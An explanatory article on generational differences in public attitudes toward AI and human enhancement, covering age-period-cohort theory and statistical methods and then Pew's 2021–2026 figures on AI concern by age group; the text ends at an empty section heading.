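# Generational change in public attitudes toward AI and human enhancement

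## What the surveys ask, and what "generation" means

In 2024, 39% of Americans under 30 and 59% of those aged 65 and over felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence in daily life. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55% among those under 30 and was again 59% among those 65 and over, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 4.

Those numbers come from McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a summary of polling by Pew Research Center, a large American survey organisation. The literature on such attitudes has grown quickly. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Pollsters have also asked about technologies that would make healthy people stronger, cleverer or longer-lived. Young and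 old people often answer differently, and what that means for the future depends on the cause. If young people hold their views because of when they were born, those views will spread as the young replace their elders. If they hold them because they are young, the views will fade as they age. If they hold them because of something that happened in the last two years, the views could change again in the next two.

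A gap that nearly closes in two years is hard to reconcile with the simplest generational explanation, that each generation keeps a fixed outlook through life. Other versions of it remain possible, since the same events can affect one age group more than another.

### Age, period and cohort

In an invented example, 60% of people in their seventies read a printed newspaper most days, but only 10% of people in their twenties do. This could be an age effect, a difference that comes from people's age or stage of life, regardless of when they were born. People may take up newspapers as they settle down, buy a home and start to care about local taxes, in which case today's young people will too. It could also be a cohort effect, a lasting difference between birth cohorts, which are groups of people born in the same year or span of years. People who grew up with a newspaper at home may have formed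 a habit and kept it, while people born later never formed it.

A period effect is a change that comes from events at a given time and affects all age groups. If free news on phones leads people of every age to cancel their newspaper subscriptions, readership falls among all of them from one survey to the next, though the gap between old and young may stay as wide as before. *Cohorts* (2006), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press reference work, gives the Great Depression as a case where comparing calendar periods is the right approach, because it affected Americans of all ages, and newspaper readership as a case where that approach is wrong.

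Age, period and cohort effects can all operate at once. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, use vocabulary as an example. People learn words as they grow up and may lose some in old age, people of all ages read less once they have television and phones, and later cohorts have had more schooling. Fosse and Winship also stress that age, period and cohort are only stand-ins for causes. Vocabulary grows through books, classrooms and conversation, and the three variables help an analyst find where to look for such causes. Data alone cannot fully separate the three effects, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

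### Why youth might leave a mark

The classic account of how early experience shapes a cohort for life is Karl Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928). Mannheim, a sociologist, argued that the order in which people have experiences matters more than the length of a generation, which some earlier writers had put at 15 years and most at 30. A person's early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", and later experiences get their meaning from it, whether they confirm it or contradict it. Even people who spend adulthood rejecting what they absorbed in youth are still guided by it, because they form their views in opposition to it. Mannheim put the start of real questioning at about seventeen.

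Two people can therefore live through the same event and experience it differently. A student who has always had a chatbot within reach and a teacher who first used one after thirty years of marking essays are both living through the arrival of AI, but only the student has it among their earliest experiences.

Popular accounts of generations tend to omit Mannheim's qualifications. People born in the same year share a "location" in history only if they also belong to the same society, so young Prussians and young Chinese in 1800 had no location in common. Young peasants whom the upheavals of the towns had not reached shared a location with urban youth, but did not form one actual generation with them until the wars against Napoleon drew them in. An actual generation can also split into "generation units" that give opposite answers to the same historical problem, as the romantic conservatives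 and liberal rationalists of early nineteenth-century Germany did. Mannheim's theory therefore predicts something closer to a cohort that argues about AI from a shared starting point than one that agrees about it, and such a pattern is much harder to see in a poll. He argued from historical examples, not measurements, so the lasting imprint is best treated as a hypothesis.

The demographer Norman Ryder moved the question from individuals to populations. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985), he described a "demographic metabolism" by which a society persists while its members die and new birth cohorts enter every year. Fosse and Winship, in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023), summarize his central insight as the idea that a population can change even if no individual in it does.

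In a hypothetical country, adults fall into five ten-year cohorts of equal size. In the four older cohorts 20% of people favour some technology, and in the youngest 70% do, so overall support is (4 × 20 + 70) ÷ 5 = 30%. Ten years later the oldest cohort has died and a new one has come of age, also at 70%. Support is now (3 × 20 + 2 × 70) ÷ 5 = 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Demographers call this cohort replacement; within-cohort change is when living people change their answers. Ryder thought adults could change, but that marriage, children and a career gradually make it harder, so young people are the most likely to adopt anything new.

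### Why the labels are arbitrary

Neither argument depends on named generations such as "Millennials". Ryder (1968), in *Cohort Analysis*, wanted to reserve "generation" for the relation between parents and children, because the word had too many other meanings, and to use "cohort" for people located together in time. But in popular usage, a generation now usually means a named band of birth cohorts, set by convention and about fifteen to eighteen years wide. Generation Z, for instance, covers birth years from 1997 to 2012.

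These boundaries are conventions. Pew Research Center's *Most Millennials Resist the 'Millennial' Label* (2015) defined Millennials as people born from 1981 to 1997, but Pew has since reclassified those born in 1997. Pew gave 3,147 adults a list of five generation names and let them choose any that fitted. Only 40% of those it classed as Millennials, then aged 18 to 34, considered themselves Millennials, and 33% chose Generation X. Among those aged 27 to 34, more chose Generation X (43%) than Millennial (35%). Baby Boomers were the exception, with 79% choosing their own label, which refers to a demographic event, the surge in births after the Second World War.

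The 40% figure is evidence against treating the label as the name of a self-conscious group, but it doesn't show that the cohort has nothing in common. Mannheim compared belonging to a generation with belonging to a class, which people do whether or not they know it, and shared experience could shape a cohort that doesn't recognise its nickname.

The sociologist Philip Cohen urged Pew to drop the labels in his *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, which other demographers and social scientists signed. He pointed to the arbitrary lengths of the generations (18, 19, 16, 16 and 16 years). In *Bye, boomers; and millennials and Gen X and Z* (2021), Cohen noted that Pew's boundaries put the sisters Venus and Serena Williams (born 1980 and 1981) in different generations, and Donald Trump (born 1946) and Michelle Obama (born 1964) in the same one.

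Pew Research Center conceded much of this in 2023. After a year-long review, it announced that it would compare generations only where it had historical data on each of them at a similar stage of life, and that even then it would not use the standard labels by default. It reasoned that the useful comparison is between young adults today and young adults in the past, which requires decades of comparable surveys. Pew had few of these because it had moved from telephone to online interviewing, and its tests showed that people answer differently online on many topics. Fortune (2023) quoted Kim Parker of Pew saying that the organisation stood by all of its earlier work.

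Hardly any research on attitudes toward AI can meet Pew's standard of comparing generations at the same age. Pew first asked Americans in 2021 how concerned they were about AI, so the answers of 25-year-olds in 2026 can't be compared with those of 25-year-olds in 1996.

Some researchers still defend the labels. In *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?* (Survey Center on American Life, 2023), Daniel Cox replied to Cohen that generational differences are becoming more important. The critics seem to be right about the labels, but their objection doesn't rule out cohort effects. Pew Research Center's *Age and generations* describes a 2015 study that grouped people by who was president when they turned 18. Those who came of age under Richard Nixon tended to vote more Democratic than people slightly older or younger, a pattern that a sixteen-year band would probably have obscured. Age brackets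 such as "under 30" also have somewhat arbitrary cut-offs, as Pew admits, but using them doesn't imply anything about what the people in them have in common.

### Fresh samples and the same people

A survey taken once can show that people of different ages answer differently, but it gives very little evidence of why. Ryder illustrated the problem with tuberculosis. Year-by-year death records seemed to show the peak age of death from the disease rising, which was hard to explain. In the 1930s, Wade Frost rearranged the records by birth cohort and found that the age pattern was much the same in every cohort, but each cohort had less tuberculosis than the one before. Older people looked worse in later records because they came from cohorts that had always had more of the disease.

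In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same question in different years. Unlike a one-time survey, this lets them follow a cohort as it ages, since the people who were 18 to 29 in 2021 are 23 to 34 in 2026. It shows only net change, so if a tenth of a cohort turns against AI while another tenth warms to it, the cohort's figure stays the same.

Panel data come from the same people at two or more times, so they show changes in both directions. They are harder to collect, and people drop out or never start. When Pew built its American Trends Panel in 2014, it invited 9,809 people, 5,338 agreed, and Pew later removed 962 who had never answered a web survey. Fosse and Winship also point out that an analyst who follows a single cohort for ten years cannot tell from its answers alone whether aging or the events of those years changed its members' attitudes.

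Pew draws the respondents for its concern question from a panel, but it publishes each wave as representative of the adult population at that date, so the published series works as a repeated cross-section. The under-30 group of 2026 shares only about seven of its twelve birth years with the under-30 group of 2021.

### Five kinds of question about AI

"Attitudes toward AI" covers at least five different things that pollsters ask about:

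- how AI makes people feel, usually some balance of concern and excitement
- what effect they expect it to have, on jobs, on society or on themselves
- how far they trust AI systems, or the companies and governments in charge of them
- what they would let an AI system do on their behalf, which turns on AI autonomy, the extent to which the system decides and acts without a person approving each step
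- which rules they would support

People's answers to one of these questions are a poor guide to their answers to another. In Pew's 2024 data, the under-30s were 20 points less likely than the over-65s to feel mainly concerned, yet slightly more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States (61% against 58%). In both 2024 and 2026, the oldest of the four age groups was the most concerned and the least likely to expect job losses, so the jobs question alone would suggest that older Americans are the least worried.

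Part of the explanation may be that older people are less willing to forecast. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) found that older adults were more unsure about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Unsure answers lower the share expecting harm, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that older adults are more hopeful. The question about feelings offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which 37% of Americans chose in 2026, so a person can be very worried about AI without being counted as "more concerned".

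Dreksler and colleagues draw on psychology to distinguish what people think about something from what they feel about it, and note that neither translates directly into what they do. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, but they are as likely to say that these tools hurt their creativity as that they help it. Dreksler and colleagues also find that people generally support careful management and regulation of AI but have low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to do it well. These views are consistent, since distrust of companies is a good reason to want rules, but support for regulation is not evidence of confidence in regulators.

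Wording and timing also make the surveys harder to interpret, and a problem specific to this subject is that people's idea of "AI" changes. A respondent in 2021 may have pictured a voice assistant or a film robot, and a respondent in 2026 a chatbot they used that morning. Even when the wording of a question stays the same, answers can therefore change because people are judging something different, as well as because they judge it differently.

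### Treatment and enhancement

Surveys about changing the human body depend on a different distinction. Treatment aims to cure or ease an illness or to restore an ability that a person has lost or lacks. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities or traits above the normal range. The same device or procedure can serve either purpose:

| Technology | As treatment | As enhancement |
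|---|---|---|
| Gene editing (altering DNA at a chosen place) | Correcting blood cells in a patient with sickle cell disease | Changing an embryo's genes for unusual strength |
| Embryo selection (choosing among embryos made by IVF) | Avoiding a serious inherited disease | Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence |
| Brain implants | Quieting the tremor of Parkinson's disease | Giving a healthy person faster recall |
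| Exoskeletons (powered frames worn on the body) | Helping a paralysed person walk | Letting a healthy soldier carry far heavier loads |

Embryo selection is hard to place in the table because it determines which child is born rather than curing anyone. So is prevention. A genetic edit that lowers a healthy baby's risk of heart disease at sixty treats no present illness, but few people would call the result superhuman. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether such cases count as treatment or enhancement, and a small change in wording can change their answer.

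What counts as normal also changes with age. Some memory loss is ordinary at eighty, so a drug that gave an eighty-year-old the memory of a thirty-year-old would be enhancement compared with other people that age, but restoration compared with the person's own past. Older respondents may well understand an offer of enhancement as a chance to regain something they had, while younger respondents understand it as a chance to go beyond what anyone has had. If so, a gap between their answers would partly reflect different interpretations of the question.

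## Why data alone cannot separate age, period and cohort

Suppose that every respondent understood a survey question in exactly the same way. A researcher who found a gap between young and old would still have to work out how much of it came from age, how much from events and how much from birth year. Most attempts start from the additive model, which sociologists took up in the 1970s:

Y = μ + age effect + period effect + cohort effect + error

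Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of people who worry about a technology, and μ is the overall average. Each effect is the amount that an age group, survey year or birth cohort adds to or subtracts from the average, and the error covers everything else. "Additive" means that the effects are summed, so being 60 makes the same difference in 1990 as in 2020.

The simplest version treats each effect as a straight line. If a is the change in Y per decade of age, p the change per decade of calendar time and c the change per decade of later birth, then

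Y = μ + a × age + p × year + c × birth year + error

Birth year is the survey year minus age, so c × birth year equals c × year − c × age. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

Y = μ + (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year + error

The model started with three slopes, but the data can determine only two numbers, a − c and p + c.

A single survey shows a − c. A respondent ten years older than another was also born ten years earlier, so the gap between them is the effect of a decade of age minus the effect of being born a decade later. Comparing people of the same age in different years, as Pew now prefers to do, shows p + c. This removes age but leaves the effects of events and birth year mixed together. Following one cohort through time shows a + p, because its members get older as the years pass. This third comparison adds no information because it is the sum of the first two: (a − c) +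 (p + c) = a + p.

Panel data therefore don't solve the problem, even when the panel covers several cohorts. A bigger sample doesn't solve it either. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, a guide for psychologists, points out that the difficulty would remain even if researchers could observe the whole population.

### One table, two stories

In the invented example below, pollsters ask people of four ages whether they worry about a new technology, in three surveys ten years apart. The figures are the percentages who say yes.

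| Age | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| 30 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| 50 | 48 | 50 | 52 |

In any one survey, worry rises by 6 percentage points per decade of age, so a − c = 6. At any given age, it rises by 2 points from one survey to the next, so p + c = 2. Among people born in 1980, worry rises from 30% to 38% to 46%, so a + p = 8.

One analyst thinks events explain the table. In this account, ageing has no effect (a = 0), the news makes everyone 8 points more worried each decade (p = 8), and each cohort is 6 points less worried than the one born ten years earlier (c = −6). Another analyst thinks ageing explains it. In this account, people become 8 points more worried with each decade of life (a = 8), events have no effect (p = 0), and each cohort is 2 points *more* worried than the one before (c = 2).

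Both stories fit every cell. The figure is 30% for 20-year-olds in 2000 and 52% for 50-year-olds in 2020, a gap of 22 points. In the events story, two decades of news add 16 points and being born in 1970 instead of 1980 adds 6. In the ageing story, three decades of life add 24 points and the earlier birth subtracts 2. No statistical test can favour either analyst, although they disagree about whether young people will make the country calmer or more worried as they replace their elders. The two stories also give the same forecast as long as every trend continues in a straight line.

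More generally, adding any number v to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves the table unchanged. Setting v = 8 turns the events story into the ageing story. Statisticians call the set of solutions that fit the table equally well the line of solutions.

Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, describes three worlds that would produce exactly the same data. In the first, the age, period and cohort slopes are all 1. In the second, the period slope is 2 and the others are zero. In the third, the age and cohort slopes are 2 and the period slope is zero. The age and cohort slopes are equal in each world, so they cancel out in a single survey. The survey would show no age gap, even in the third world, where both effects are large. A survey in which young and old agree is therefore not evidence that birth year doesn't matter.

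Graphing the data doesn't help much either. Bell plots the same invented health data twice. Health seems to improve with age when he connects points from the same year, but seems to get worse when he connects points from the same cohort.

### What the data do fix

Without any assumptions, analysts can still learn the sums above and the fitted value for every cell, which is the same at every point on the line of solutions.

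The data can also rule out some explanations. In the invented table, the age slope a is always 6 more than the cohort slope c, so people can't be worrying less as they age while later cohorts worry more. Fosse and Winship show that the data always leave between two and four of the eight possible combinations of rising and falling slopes, and here they leave four.

The data can identify curvature, meaning any departure from a straight line. If worry had jumped by 10 points at every age in 2010 and fallen back by 2020, no combination of age and cohort effects could reproduce the jump, so an analyst could safely attribute it to something about 2010. Bell describes a study of twentieth-century mortality that ignored the straight-line trends and still found effects of the two world wars in particular years and of the 1919 influenza pandemic in particular birth cohorts.

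It is easy to read too much into curvature, though. An age pattern that dips below its trend line in the middle could be a real U-shape or a slight bend in a steep climb, depending on the line's unknown slope.

The spacing of the data also matters. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes a 2023 result for tables whose age bands are wider than the gaps between surveys. With ten-year age bands and yearly surveys, for instance, an analyst can move any pattern that repeats every ten years from the period effects to the cohort effects without changing the fit. Some of the period and cohort curvature is then as uncertain as the slopes, and statisticians have warned since at least 2006 that the resulting artefact can look like a real cycle. Most published polling on AI also combines frequent surveys with broad age groups.

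### Picking one point on the line

Researchers usually want one answer, so they add an assumption that selects one. Most leave out age, period or cohort, which assumes that the omitted variable has neither a slope nor any curvature. The data determine curvature but not slope, so only the curvature part of this assumption can be tested. Fosse and Winship recommend always running the test, but few studies do.

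**Equality constraints** were the most common remedy in the 1970s and 1980s. The analyst assumes that two groups, usually neighbours, have the same effect, which gives the model a unique solution. In the invented table, three such assumptions fit the data perfectly but give different answers. Assuming that 2000 and 2010 had equal effects gives p = 0 and the ageing story. Assuming that ages 20 and 30 have equal effects gives a = 0 and the events story. Assuming that two neighbouring cohorts have equal effects gives c = 0, a = 6 and p = 2, with no difference between generations.

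The assumption concerns only two groups, but it fixes every slope. If the true difference between ages 20 and 30 is 1 point instead of zero, each slope is wrong by 1 point per decade, and the estimated gap between the 1950 and 2000 cohorts is wrong by 5 points. Bell notes that even labelling the 18-year-olds in a dataset as 19 will make the software return estimates, but this is not evidence that they are accurate.

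Constraints can work when there is a real reason for them. A well-known study of tuberculosis assumed, on medical grounds, that children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 had the same risk. A researcher with several such reasons can impose several constraints at once and check whether they are jointly compatible with the data.

**The intrinsic estimator** replaces the analyst's choice with a general rule. It finds all the solutions that fit the data best, then picks the one whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. In other words, it picks the point on the line closest to zero. Applied to the three slopes of the invented table, this rule gives a = 4.7, p = 3.3 and c = −1.3. (The full estimator works with a separate effect for every age group, year and cohort, so its figures would be a little different.)

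Columbia Public Health's teaching page *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* describes the constraint as less subjective than the older kind and reports that validation studies support the method. Its defenders also point out that it is unbiased, but this means only that its estimates average out over many samples to the point the rule selects, which may not be the truth. Nothing about public opinion makes small effects more likely than large ones. The estimates also depend on the layout of the table. If pollsters ran another survey in 2030 and the pattern continued exactly, the estimated slopes would still change. Fosse and Winship are unenthusiastic and cite an older verdict that it is "a methodological absurdity" to apply one all-purpose model to outcomes as different as tuberculosis deaths and voter turnout.

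Multilevel models are the method readers of recent research are most likely to meet. They were designed for grouped data, such as pupils within schools. In the age-period-cohort version, each respondent belongs to both a survey year and a cohort. The model fits a smooth curve for age, then gives each year and each cohort its own departure from that curve, assuming the departures scatter around zero.

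Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* demonstrates the method on nearly 60 years of census survey data. Pew used the model to predict what share of people who were 23 to 38 in one of four years would be married if they all had the traits of a single generation. The model predicted 38% if they were all Millennials and 68% if they were all from the Silent Generation or older. Using the same procedure, Pew found no clear generational differences in how often young adults moved house, which reversed one of its earlier conclusions.

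Placing age on a different level from period and cohort lets the software run, but it doesn't remove the identity between them. Bell and several other methodologists have found that the model usually estimates a cohort slope of about zero. This is apparently because cohorts are usually the most numerous groups, so a steady trend across them adds the most scatter, and the fitting favors solutions with little scatter. Fosse and Winship applied the model to decades of American data on party independence, trust in other people and vocabulary, and each time the cohort effects fluctuated around a flat line. In the invented table, a flat cohort line means a = 6, p = 2 and no generational difference.

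Pew's marriage result is a clear exception to the flat line, and the same reasoning may explain why. Pew sorted people into five generations but dozens of survey years, so the model would have penalized a trend across years more heavily and tended to assign it to generations instead. The decline in marriage may really be generational, but the model's output isn't strong evidence that it is.

Reither, Land and colleagues (2015) responded to such criticism in *Clarifying Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort Models*, arguing that the models perform well when their basic assumptions hold and that the critics had tested them on an artificial mixture of effects. Defenders have also argued that real trends are never perfectly straight. Neither reply seems to meet the objection, because a mostly straight trend still has a straight part, and the data can't show whether the assumption about that part holds.

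The criticism has changed practice less than one might expect. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) cites Bell on the identification problem but still treats cohort effects as random deviations around zero. *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits* (2026), a study of personality, uses the same type of model to rank the influence of age, period and cohort.

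### Measuring the causes instead

Birth year only stands in for causes such as schooling and media, so researchers who could measure those causes could use them instead. Age and survey date don't fix these causes exactly, as they do birth year, because people born in the same year differ in how much schooling they had.

An early form of the idea replaced one variable with one proxy, for example the survey year with that year's unemployment rate. Winship and Harding's (2008) *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* generalised it using the front-door criterion, a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's example, an unknown genetic factor might cause both smoking and cancer, which would bias a direct comparison of smokers and non-smokers. But if smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, a researcher can estimate the effect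 of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then multiply the two.

Applied to the invented table, the steps would be as follows:

- Suppose that birth year affects worry only through the number of years that people used computers at school.
- Estimate how that number changes across cohorts. Say it rises by 2 years per decade of birth.
- Estimate how worry changes with each year of school computing among people of the same age in the same survey. Say it falls by 1.5 points.
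- Multiply, to get c = −3. Since a − c = 6 and p + c = 2, it follows that a = 3 and p = 5.

Winship and Harding's method requires the full set of mechanisms for only one of the three variables (age, period or cohort), and the effects of the other two can then be estimated. They applied it to political alienation in the United States, using measures such as education, church attendance, unemployment and the Watergate scandal, and concluded that period effects dominated. Their model also made many more predictions than were needed to estimate the effects, so they could check it against the data, and it fitted well.

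The weak point is the word "only" in the first step. In *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) simulated deaths from heart disease to see how the approach can fail in realistic conditions. They examined missing mechanisms, mechanisms that depend on more than one of age, period and cohort, and outside factors that affect both the mechanism and the outcome. Missing a mechanism biases the estimates of all three effects, including the two the researcher thought needed no special treatment. They consider it unlikely that a study could include every mechanism in practice, even for one variable.

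Winship and Harding's check can catch some of these failures. If the measured causes fully explain the effect of birth year, no cohort curvature should remain once the model includes them. But the check would miss an omitted cause that changed steadily from one cohort to the next, because such a cause would leave no curvature. Bell adds that the approach helps least where researchers don't yet understand the process, and that is surely true of attitudes to AI at present.

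### Bounds

Fosse and Winship propose that researchers work out the line of solutions, state some modest assumptions, and report the range of values that remain rather than a single answer. Every solution to the invented table satisfies a = 8 − p and c = 2 − p, so a limit on any one slope also limits the other two. The table below adds assumptions one at a time, with slopes in points per decade.

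| Assumption added | Age (a) | Period (p) | Cohort (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing doesn't reduce worry | 0 or more | 8 or less | −6 or more |
| Events since 2000 haven't reduced worry | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | −6 to +2 |
| Ageing adds at most 4 points per decade | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | −6 to −2 |

With the first two assumptions, later cohorts could be either more or less worried than earlier ones. With all three, they must be less worried, by between 2 and 6 points per decade of birth. The cohort effect c is negative whenever ageing adds less than 6 points per decade, so raising the limit on ageing from 4 to 5 would not change the conclusion. A critic who thinks ageing adds 7 points would conclude that later cohorts are more worried, and the disagreement would be about the size of the ageing effect. With an equality constraint or an intrinsic estimator, readers could not have seen that the conclusion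 depends on this number.

Real data have curves, so assumptions about the shape of an effect can limit its unknown slope. Suppose a researcher believes that an outcome never falls with age, but the age curve, with the unknown slope removed, falls by as much as 2 units between two neighbouring age groups. The slope must then be at least 2 units per age group to cancel the fall.

Fosse and Winship demonstrate this with a ten-word vocabulary test that 23,824 white American-born men aged 30 or over took in repeated surveys. In their units, the data fixed a + p at −0.12 and p + c at 0.38. If vocabulary doesn't decline with age overall, then p is at most −0.12 and c is at least 0.51, so later cohorts know more words. They then assumed only that vocabulary grows until 45 and doesn't grow continuously afterwards. That put c between roughly 0.5 and 3.3, a very wide range but entirely positive.

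To narrow the range, they measured one cause, education, and got a cohort slope of 0.89. They treated this as a maximum because other changes across cohorts, such as more television and fewer newspapers, probably reduced vocabulary. The final range was about 0.5 to 0.9, and the conclusion that cohort effects dominate seems fairly secure. The upper limit, however, depends on the assumption that television reduced vocabulary and that no omitted influence raised it by more.

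Assumptions can sometimes narrow the range of possible estimates almost to a point. In an analysis of American homicide rates, Fosse and Winship did this by assuming that the risk rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood, and that the crack epidemic of the late 1980s didn't reduce killing. The result still depends on the quality of the assumptions, and Bell warns that plausible ones can be false. Someone might assume that medical progress means death rates can only fall over time, overlooking the effect of worsening diets. Narrowing the range this way is still the best method for attitude data, because it shows readers which assumptions the result depends on.

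### Cohort effects as interactions

All of these methods accept the additive model, but other researchers think the model itself is a mistake. Schulhofer-Wohl and Yang (2016), in *Modeling the Evolution of Age and Cohort Effects*, object that under it, ageing works the same way in every era, current events affect all ages equally and cohorts never change.

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, draw on Ryder's view that social change creates distinct cohorts because it affects people of different ages differently and the consequences last. On this view a cohort effect is an interaction between age and period, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An event that moves everyone equally therefore can't create a cohort effect, although the additive model allows one. Columbia Public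 Health also gives this interaction as epidemiologists' definition of a cohort effect.

In the invented table, worry rises by 2 points at every age in every decade. There is no interaction, so there is no cohort effect by Luo and Hodges' definition, and neither the events story nor the ageing story should include one. If an event in 2010 had frightened only the 20-year-olds, worry among them might be 42% instead of 32% that year, and 50% instead of 40% in 2020, when they were 30. Two cells on one diagonal of the table would then be 10 points above the general pattern, which is a cohort effect on Ryder's account.

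Luo and Hodges' model has this form:

Y = μ + age effect + period effect + (age × period) interaction + error

The analyst first tests whether the interactions as a whole explain anything. If they do, the analyst tests each diagonal, which holds the cells of a single cohort. For cohorts that stand out, the analyst then averages the departures and checks whether they grow, stay the same or fade as the cohort ages. If the 30-year-olds of 2020 had stood at 43%, most of the shock would have faded. The additive model can't show fading, because it gives each cohort a single constant effect.

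The model needs no arbitrary constraint, but it has limits. Luo and Hodges warn against drawing conclusions about cohorts with only one or two cells, usually the oldest and youngest. That includes the cohort in the example above, and it will include the youngest adults in any survey of attitudes to AI for years to come. A significant interaction may also have no diagonal pattern.

A more serious limit is that the interaction approach can detect breaks between cohorts but not steady trends across them. If schools taught each new cohort slightly more than the last, at a constant pace for a century, and adults learned nothing new, the change would affect only the young and last for life, just as Ryder described. But in a table of ages and years, it would produce the same increase at every age, with no interaction, and the model would attribute it to age and period. The additive model includes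 such trends but cannot measure them.

### What the sceptics conclude

Bell concludes that the three effects cannot be separated without strong theoretical knowledge of at least one of them, and that researchers should state their assumptions openly instead of leaving them implicit in the software. He quotes the sociologist Norval Glenn, who described the search for a purely statistical solution as "repeated attempts to do something that is logically impossible". By 1979, Ryder had come to call the separate contributions of age, period and cohort "a question without an answer" and thought that researchers should stop wasting time on it.

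Ryder preferred to describe how each cohort changes as it ages and how successive cohorts differ. In 2023, Fosse and Winship turned this into a formal method that reports the sum of the age and period slopes (a + p) within cohorts and the sum of the period and cohort slopes (p + c) between them, along with the curvature. It requires no assumptions about the separate slopes. When they applied it to Americans' attachment to political parties, they found that attachment grew strongly within cohorts but was much lower in each later cohort. Willard Rodgers had earlier argued that such sums are often meaningless, since a rise within cohorts could come from ageing or from the times. That ambiguity is real, and it prevents the sums from showing whether today's young people will change their minds at forty. But an accurate description of combined effects is still better than a separation that depends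 on an arbitrary rule.

Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, offers the best reply to the sceptics. He accepts the algebra but points out that it applies only to straight-line trends, which historical theories about cohorts rarely predict. Those theories predict that people who were a particular age when something happened will differ from those born just before and after them.

His example is the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave American women the vote in 1920. If growing up without the vote taught women that voting was not for them, then the women who had lived longest under the old rules should have voted least, relative to men of their cohort, for the rest of their lives. The gap should have shrunk in later cohorts and disappeared among women too young in 1920 to have noticed the exclusion. Firebaugh and Chen found this pattern in a 1995 study of national elections between 1952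 and 1988, at least 32 years after the amendment. The comparison with men removes whatever ageing and events did to both sexes alike, and the theory predicts in which cohorts the gap should close.

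## How American concern about AI changed by age, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about AI in six surveys since November 2021. Six surveys are few for the methods described above, and Pew publishes results for only four age groups. But opinion has changed so quickly that even these data are enough to rule out several explanations.

### The question and the panel

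Since December 2022, Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers and always puts "equally both" last. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining that such programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures (Pew Research Center, 2026).

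The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited was 37% under the old wording in 2021 and 38% under the new wording thirteen months later. The change in wording probably made little difference, though it could have hidden a real shift in opinion. Readers who distrust the 2021 figures can start from 2022 without losing much.

Pew now recruits its American Trends Panel by mailing invitations to random home addresses, and it draws a sample of the members for each survey. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 members it sampled took part, a response rate of 86%. That rate covers only people already on the panel. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 12% of the people it tried to recruit answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of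 3%.

Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, the 2024 vote and frequency of internet use, among other traits. Weighting can't correct the results if people who are willing to join a survey panel feel differently about AI from otherwise similar people who aren't. Pew also began including telephone interviews after June 2024, but only 126 of the 3,488 respondents in June 2026 answered by phone, too few to explain changes as large as the ones below.

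### Concern by age group

The table shows McClain and Park's figures for the percentage of each age group who felt more concerned than excited. The last column is the figure for those aged 65 and over minus the figure for those under 30, in percentage points.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 12 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 16 |
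| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 19 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 4 |

From 2021 to 2024, each age group was more concerned about AI than the next younger one. By 2026, people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned, and only the over-65s were more concerned than the under-30s. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups grew from 12 points to 20, then mostly closed after 2024 as the youngest group became more concerned.

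The biggest change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s, 14 among people aged 30 to 49 and 16 in each of the two older groups. Concern jumped at every age at once, so it is safe to call this a period effect. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, which makes the arrival of chatbots the most obvious possible cause. The figures can't confirm this, because other events in those months could explain them equally well.

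The figure for all adults hardly moved after 2023. Over the next three years, concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. McClain and Park emphasise the continued rise among the young, but a good explanation of the trend would also have to cover the fall among the 50-to-64s.

Among under-30s, the share who felt mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 17% in 2023 and 11% in 2026. The share who gave the mixed answer or no answer fell from 41% to 34% between 2023 and 2026. Among 50-to-64s, excitement barely changed over the same three years, from 7% to 8%, while the share who gave the mixed answer or none rose from 34% to 45%. On balance, the older group went from mainly worried to ambivalent.

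### Could new adults account for the rise?

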